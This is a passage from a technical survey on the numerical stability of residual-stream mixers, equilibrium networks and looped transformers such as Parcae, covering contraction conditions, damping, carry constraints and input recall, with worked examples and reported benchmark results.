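Ordinary mHC did not have this problem, but it also gained little from mixing. Four unmixed streams came within 0.004 of it at every depth, which is about the variation between runs. Mild mixing in the first two layers did slightly better than no mixing on this dataset, but on a second dataset the advantage was at most 0.001. At 6 billion parameters, *cmHC* finished with a loss 0.002 below mHC's. In a test at 300 billion parameters, the gap was larger, 0.016, but only at step 2,000.

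In an ablation by Xie and colleagues, the mixer accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 by which hyper-connections lowered the loss. This seems to contradict the point above, but it does not show that doubly stochastic mixing helps, because the mixers were unconstrained. The ablation also held the read and write weights fixed and equal. If the streams start as copies and receive equal writes, a doubly stochastic mixer leaves them identical and has no effect.

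### Mixing without shrinking

With negative entries, a matrix can mix streams without erasing their differences. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix with one −1/2 in each row and column and 1/2 everywhere else preserves the length of every vector, and its rows and columns sum to 1. Liu and colleagues allow any mixer of spectral norm 1 whose rows and columns sum to 1. They construct it from its singular values, so the network can learn how much to shrink each direction in which the streams differ.

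In the 0.75-billion-parameter model, two of the three singular values that act on differences stayed near 1, while the third fell as low as 0.77. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 47.1%, compared with 46.1% for both mHC and an ordinary residual network. In two larger models, the new mixers beat mHC by 0.8 and 1.2 points. They also beat a version with the mixer fixed at the identity, which suggests that mixing can help when it doesn't have to erase differences.

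*oHC* (2026) goes further and makes every mixer orthogonal, using a formula based on quaternions. These mixers preserve the total size of the streams, but Li and colleagues point out that they do not necessarily preserve the mean.

The identity, doubly stochastic mixers and orthogonal mixers all have spectral norm 1, so a designer has to train networks to choose between them, as with the nonexpansive layers for image classifiers. However, each mixer's smallest singular value shows how much it can shrink its input.

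## Looped and equilibrium networks

A network with several residual streams has a different mixer at every layer, so one layer can undo some of what another amplifies. A looped network instead applies the same block of layers, with the same weights, at every step. A block of k layers run T times applies as many layers as a network of depth kT but stores weights for only k layers.

A growth factor above 1 is more dangerous in a loop than in an ordinary stack. Neighbouring layers in a stack rarely stretch the same direction most, but a loop near a fixed point multiplies a small disturbance by nearly the same Jacobian at every iteration. The fastest-growing component comes to dominate, as in power iteration, and the whole disturbance then grows at that component's rate. If the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 1.1, a disturbance along the matching eigenvector doubles about every 7 iterations. Many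 looped models also run for more iterations on harder inputs, so a designer can't count on the loop stopping before the growth matters.

### Equilibrium networks and the monotone condition

A deep equilibrium model, a design that Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, uses the fixed point itself as the output. In the simplest version, the state z* for an input x satisfies

z* = σ(Wz* + Ux + b),

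where σ is the activation function. Any equation solver can find z*, and the gradient follows from the equation at z* alone, so training doesn't need to store the intermediate states. The weakness, as Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, point out, is that a solution may not exist or may not be unique.

The equilibrium equation has exactly one solution for every input if the spectral norm of W is below 1, because the update is then a contraction. Winston and Kolter guarantee the same with a weaker condition, which is that for some positive m, the symmetric part of W, (W + Wᵀ)/2, has no eigenvalue above 1 − m. This keeps the one-sided Lipschitz constant of W below 1 but allows its ordinary Lipschitz constant to be arbitrarily large.

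For example, z = ReLU(−3z + 4) has the single solution z = 1, although W = −3 has norm 3. Plain iteration from 0 misses it and alternates between 0 and 4 forever. A damped version for ReLU moves only part of the way at each step:

zₖ₊₁ = ReLU((1 − α)zₖ + α(Wzₖ + Ux + b)).

With α = 0.1, the states run 0, 0.4, 0.64, 0.78 and converge to 1. Convergence is certain for any positive α below 2m/‖I − W‖², which is 0.5 here. (The published condition also allows equality, but at exactly 0.5 this example alternates between 0 and 2.)

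A large norm still makes the solution slower to compute. If W turns a vector by 90° and multiplies its length by 10, the condition holds with m = 1, but α must stay below 0.02. Even with the best α, halving the error bound takes about 140 iterations. Winston and Kolter also use Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for any positive α and usually needs fewer iterations, but it requires inverting a matrix that depends on W.

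Training normally pushes W outside the condition, so the network builds W from two unconstrained matrices A and B:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ.

The term −AᵀA can only lower the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, and B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric, so it does not affect them.

The condition also limits how sensitive the output is to the input. Suppose x changes by Δx and the solution by Δz. Summing the slope inequalities that LipSDP uses gives Δz·(WΔz + UΔx − Δz) ≥ 0, so m‖Δz‖² ≤ Δz·UΔx. The Lipschitz constant from x to z* is at most ‖U‖/m, whatever the norm of W.

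A larger m allows larger errors in the weights, because changing W by a matrix E lowers m by at most ‖E‖. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) notes that the formula for W lets a designer build in a target margin. The theory covers dense and convolutional maps followed by a suitable activation, but a transformer block does not have this form.

### Damping a transformer loop

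A weaker, local condition applies to any differentiable block. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, show that damping can stabilise a fixed point if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has a real part below 1. Damping adds a fraction η of the block's output to a fraction 1 − η of the old state, which changes each eigenvalue λ to 1 + η(λ − 1). *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) shows that η must be below 2(1 − Re λ)/|λ − 1|² for every eigenvalue to make the fixed point stable.

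For the pair 0.5 ± 2i, whose absolute value is 2.06, the undamped loop spirals outwards. Damping with any positive η below 0.235 makes it spiral inwards. But damping can't stabilize a loop with an eigenvalue of 1.1, because that eigenvalue becomes 1 + 0.1η, which is still above 1. The condition doesn't determine whether the loop ever comes close to the fixed point.

The looped model of Movahedi and colleagues multiplies the state by a learned factor between iterations and adds the input again, so it converges if that factor times the layers' Lipschitz constant is below 1. Nothing enforced this contraction condition in practice, and the state oscillated on some inputs, so they made the model lower η whenever progress stalls. The loop stops when the state nearly equals the block's undamped output or when η becomes too small, so it can stop without having converged. They found that the model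 outperformed other looped models of about 7 million parameters on sudoku, maze and state-tracking tasks.

### Parcae

Most looped language models run for a chosen number of iterations instead of solving for a fixed point, and their states can explode during training. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace much of this instability to one part of the loop. They write the update as

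hₜ₊₁ = Āhₜ + B̄e + R(hₜ, e).

Here h is the state, e is the encoded input, and R contains the nonlinear part of the transformer layers. The loop adds e at every iteration. The matrix Ā is the carry, which determines how much of the old state the linear path keeps.

Without R, the loop is a linear system, and its state stays bounded if the spectral radius of Ā is below 1. Earlier designs did not ensure a radius below 1. Some added the input directly to the state, which makes Ā the identity, with a radius of 1. Others concatenated the state and the input and multiplied them by a learned matrix, which does not constrain the radius.

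Parcae makes Ā diagonal and computes each entry as

exp(−Δ · exp(a)),

where a is any learned number and Δ is a learned positive step size. The exponent is always negative, so the entry always lies between 0 and 1. With Δ = 1, for example, a = 0 gives a carry of 0.37 and a = −3 gives 0.95. For such a matrix, the spectral norm and the spectral radius both equal the largest entry.

When Prairie and colleagues trained the earlier design with an unconstrained matrix, the matrix's learned spectral radius was at least 1 in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in the runs that converged. The table shows which designs converged at each learning rate. The middle design normalizes the residual state inside the loop.

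| Learning rate | Earlier looped design | With residual normalization | Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | Converged | Converged | Converged |
| 0.0004 | Diverged | Converged | Converged |
| 0.0006 | Diverged | Diverged | Converged |
| 0.0008 | Diverged | Diverged | Converged |
| 0.001 | Diverged | Diverged | Converged |

An ablation on a 140-million-parameter model is evidence that the carry contributes to instability. The looped model diverged without the constraint and reached a validation loss of 2.97 at eight iterations with it. Its loss after one iteration was still 8.99, but drawing a separate number of iterations for each training sequence reduced that to 3.38. Normalizing e lowered the loss further, to 3.28 at one iteration and 2.95 at eight, and prevented loss spikes late in longer runs, so the carry was not the only source of instability.

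Parcae's constraint also replaces a full matrix with a diagonal one, and that change alone could have helped. Buehlmaier came closer to isolating the effect of the limit by comparing Parcae's carry with a single unconstrained number in a tiny language model. At the highest learning rate, the unconstrained carry rose to 1.84 and the norm of the state to 9,570, whereas the constrained carry stayed below 0.8. The loss remained finite in both cases because the model normalizes the state before making predictions, so the state can explode without the loss curve showing it.

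Prairie and colleagues then compared Parcae with ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters and training data. Lower perplexity is better, and Core is a combined score on language benchmarks.

| Parameters | Perplexity, transformer | Perplexity, Parcae | Core, transformer | Core, Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 13.00 | 14.04 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 17.46 | 20.00 |
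| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 22.42 | 25.07 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 11.42 | 25.45 | 28.44 |

On Core, the 770-million-parameter Parcae model nearly matched a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer. But Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so it applies about 3.3 times as many layers per token as a transformer of the same size.

In a comparison at equal computation and size, looping helped only when the budget was large enough. At 370 million parameters and the smallest budget, the looped model scored 15.2 on Core, against 16.8 for the same design without looping. At the largest budget, it scored 20.1 against 18.1. After training, running more iterations than the average used in training brought little gain. Prairie and colleagues report perplexity up to about 6% lower than that of earlier looped models.

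### What a carry below 1 guarantees

If the largest carry ρ is below 1 and the block's output never exceeds B in norm, the state eventually stays within about B/(1 − ρ) of the origin. Such a B exists for the normalized blocks that Buehlmaier studied. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point, because a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves some point in place.

Neither fact means that the loop converges. Take a state of one number with the update

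h becomes 0.5h − 2tanh(2h).

The carry is 0.5, the block's output never exceeds 2 in size, and 0 is a fixed point. From almost any other start, the state ends up alternating between about 1.32 and −1.32. The block has a Lipschitz constant of 4, so the addition rule gives 4.5 for the whole loop. To prove that a loop contracts by this rule, a designer needs

carry + Lipschitz constant of the block < 1.

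*RD-ViT* (He, 2026) blurs the distinction. This vision transformer for medical images uses the same kind of carry as Parcae, and the paper first says that a carry below 1 is sufficient for a contraction. It then gives the correct condition, but argues that the measured carry of 0.36 and a "bounded" block satisfy it. With that carry, the condition holds only if the block's Lipschitz constant is below 0.64, and the paper doesn't report measuring that constant. Boundedness doesn't guarantee it, since a bounded function such as tanh(1000x) can be extremely steep. If the transformer block also keeps its usual residual connection, which the formula doesn't specify, the linear paths alone add up to 1.36.

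The model trained with eight iterations and kept the same accuracy with up to sixteen. But it freezes each image patch once a halting score passes a threshold, which by the end of training happened after 1.4 iterations on average. The extra iterations may therefore have changed little, whether or not the loop contracts.

*Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same carry in a model that predicts how an environment responds to actions. It also claims more than the constraint proves when it concludes that the model's predictions are "provably stable" over long sequences. The constraint limits only the linear path, and a proof that prediction errors decay would also need a bound on the nonlinear block.

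### Loops that settle without contracting

The contraction test also wrongly rejects some loops that settle. Buehlmaier studied small Parcae-style loops with random weights and LayerNorm. When the carry was the same in every coordinate, every fixed point that passed a strict convergence check had a Jacobian with a spectral norm above 1 and a spectral radius below 1. A small enough disturbance can therefore grow for a while, but it eventually dies out. The table shows results for one set of random weights as the carry rises.

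| Carry | Carry + block constant | Spectral norm of the loop | Spectral radius of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.93 | 1.74 | 0.928 |
| 0.50 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.901 |
| 0.70 | 1.53 | 1.30 | 0.968 |
| 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.974 |
| 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.986 |

These block constants are local, measured at the fixed point. They fall as the carry ρ rises because a loop that keeps more of its state settles at a larger state, and normalization makes the block less sensitive to larger inputs. At a fixed point, the block's output must replace exactly what the carry loses, so the size of the state is the size of that output divided by 1 − ρ. The block constant was roughly 2.5(1 − ρ). Adding the carry gives a total of about 1 + 1.5(1 − ρ), which approaches 1 as ρ rises but never drops below it.

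A higher carry therefore improves the contraction bound but tends to make the loop settle more slowly. The settling speed depends on the spectral margin, which is 1 minus the spectral radius. LayerNorm's output doesn't change when all of a token's entries shift by the same amount, so only the carry acts on such a shift. This makes the carry ρ an eigenvalue of the loop and limits the margin to at most 1 − ρ. Averaged over the random initialisations that settled, the margin fell from 0.159 at a carry of 0.3 to 0.012 at 0.95.

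A loop with a lower spectral norm can even converge more slowly. With a carry of 0.5 in all 32 coordinates, the spectral norm was 1.48 and the loop settled in 168 iterations. Raising a single coordinate's carry to 0.99 lowered the norm to 0.992, which passes the contraction test at the fixed point, but the loop then took 1,535 iterations to settle. The largest carry is therefore a better guide to convergence speed than the average.

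The margin also shrank with width. These results are for a carry of 0.9, with 100 initialisations per width. The middle columns give averages over the loops that settled, and the last column gives the number of loops that stayed bounded but did not settle within 20,000 iterations.

| Width | Spectral margin | Spectral norm | Iterations to settle | Did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.021 | 1.07 | 1,200 | 17 |
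| 64 | 0.015 | 1.07 | 1,700 | 20 |
| 128 | 0.009 | 1.08 | 3,300 | 19 |
| 256 | 0.006 | 1.08 | 4,800 | 29 |

If the trend continued to a width of 2,048, the margin would be about 0.0014. That is a long way to extrapolate from random weights, and the number of attention heads grew with the width. At a carry of 0.3, the margin stayed near 0.10 up to a width of 256.

Buehlmaier checked how strict the contraction condition is in a simpler loop with tanh and no attention. The condition guaranteed convergence for weight scales below 0.117, but the loop still converged at a scale of 0.25 and did not converge at 0.30. The condition was too strict by a factor of at least two because it assumes tanh has its steepest slope everywhere.

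### Answers that appear before the loop settles

Even a loop that converges may be useless at its fixed point. Buehlmaier trained a small model to copy a symbol across a gap of six positions. Each position could attend only to itself and its predecessor, so the symbol needed seven iterations to arrive. The model was trained with eight iterations and answered every test case correctly at that number. Accuracy fell to 89% at nine iterations and 42% at ten, and was no better than guessing from twelve onwards.

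Training made the settled state more stable, lowering its spectral radius from 0.84 to about 0.72. At the eighth iteration, when the model produced its output, the local spectral radius was above 1. The model's own output layer could not recover the symbol from the settled state, though a separately trained one might.

With a fixed number of iterations, models learned the task with the carry fixed at 0.5, 0.02 or even 0. A learned carry ended near its starting value of 0.5, and setting it to 0 after training reduced accuracy to chance. The trained model therefore depended on the carry, though Buehlmaier does not explain how. When the number of iterations varied between 7 and 16 during training, models with a carry of 0.5 learned at least part of the task, but those with 0.02 or 0 stayed at chance. The larger carry may simply make optimization easier, as a skip connection does. The better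 of two models trained with variable depth and a learned carry answered well across the training range of iterations, but not outside it.

These experiments used a width of 32, four attention heads and 14 symbols. Parcae's language models are far larger and use RMSNorm, so the copying results may not apply to them.

### Why a contracting loop needs the input again

If a loop's update is a contraction and the input is used only as the starting state, the loop loses the input as it iterates. By Banach's theorem, the update has one fixed point, and the loop converges to it from every starting state. For example, the update h → 0.5h converges to 0 from any start. The update h → 0.5h + x converges to 2x, which still depends on the input x because x is added at every iteration. In work on looped networks, this repeated access to the input is called recall.

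*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) extends the argument to loops that contract only near their fixed points. Under a mild assumption, a smooth loop without recall has at most countably many fixed points for almost every choice of weights, and only finitely many if normalization confines the state to a bounded region. The input can determine which of these points the loop reaches but cannot move the point continuously. Learning this dependence is also hard, because the gradient with respect to the input shrinks exponentially once the loop settles at an attracting point. At a spectral radius of 0.9, a hundred iterations multiply the gradient by about 0.00003.

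The experiments fit this account. Labovich trained networks to compute prefix sums (running totals of a string of bits) on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. Every network without recall scored 0%. On chess and sudoku, where the input size stayed the same, networks without recall had some success but scored far below those with recall on the harder test problems.

Even with recall, it is unclear where to put the normalization. Labovich found that recall worked reliably with normalization after each iteration. Movahedi and colleagues instead found that normalizing after each residual addition kept the states bounded but stopped extra iterations from helping on a state-tracking task. They got better results by normalizing before each layer and scaling the residual paths. Parcae also trains without normalizing the residual state.

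### Conformal loops

Adding the input again preserves the input, but not what earlier iterations computed from it. *Rotate the Loop* (Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues, 2026) argues that Parcae's diagonal carry damages those intermediate results by shrinking each coordinate at a different rate. With carries of 0.9 and 0.5, the carry alone turns a state of (1, 1) into about (0.35, 0.001) after ten iterations. Almost any other starting state also ends up pointing along the first coordinate, and a later normalization cannot restore the lost direction.

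Their alternative is a conformal carry, cQ, where Q is orthogonal and c lies between 0 and 1. It preserves the angles between vectors and shrinks every vector by the same factor, which normalization can largely undo. In practice, the carry pairs up the coordinates and rotates each pair by a learned angle. It also divides the coordinates into groups, each with its own c, so that some information can last longer than the rest.

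Zemtsov and colleagues tested this on a task in which the model reads 128 permutations of five objects and tracks their combined effect. When the task used only even permutations, the final answer was correct in 89.4% of cases with two groups and 69.2% with Parcae's carry, averaged over ten runs. When it used all permutations, accuracy was 80.8% and 53.1%, respectively.

Rotation accounted for the smaller part of the gain. In the even-permutation test, a carry that shared shrinkage rates within two groups but had no rotations scored 81.0%. A carry that rotated every pair but gave each pair its own rate beat Parcae by only 4.9 points. The number of groups also mattered, since carries with four or eight groups did worse than Parcae's. Preserving angles was not enough by itself. In a test with at most 16 training iterations, an orthogonal carry built with the Cayley transform scored 27.4%, compared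 with 40.8% for the diagonal carry.

The conformal carry also improved language models with 60, 140 and 370 million parameters. At the largest size, its perplexity was 18.7 after one iteration, 12.7 after eight and 12.4 after 48, compared with 19.4, 14.9 and 14.9 for Parcae's carry. Zemtsov and colleagues trained each size only once with each carry, but the gap at 48 iterations was close to 17% at all three sizes. Both carries started training with the same contraction rate, so their initial Lipschitz constants could not have predicted the difference.
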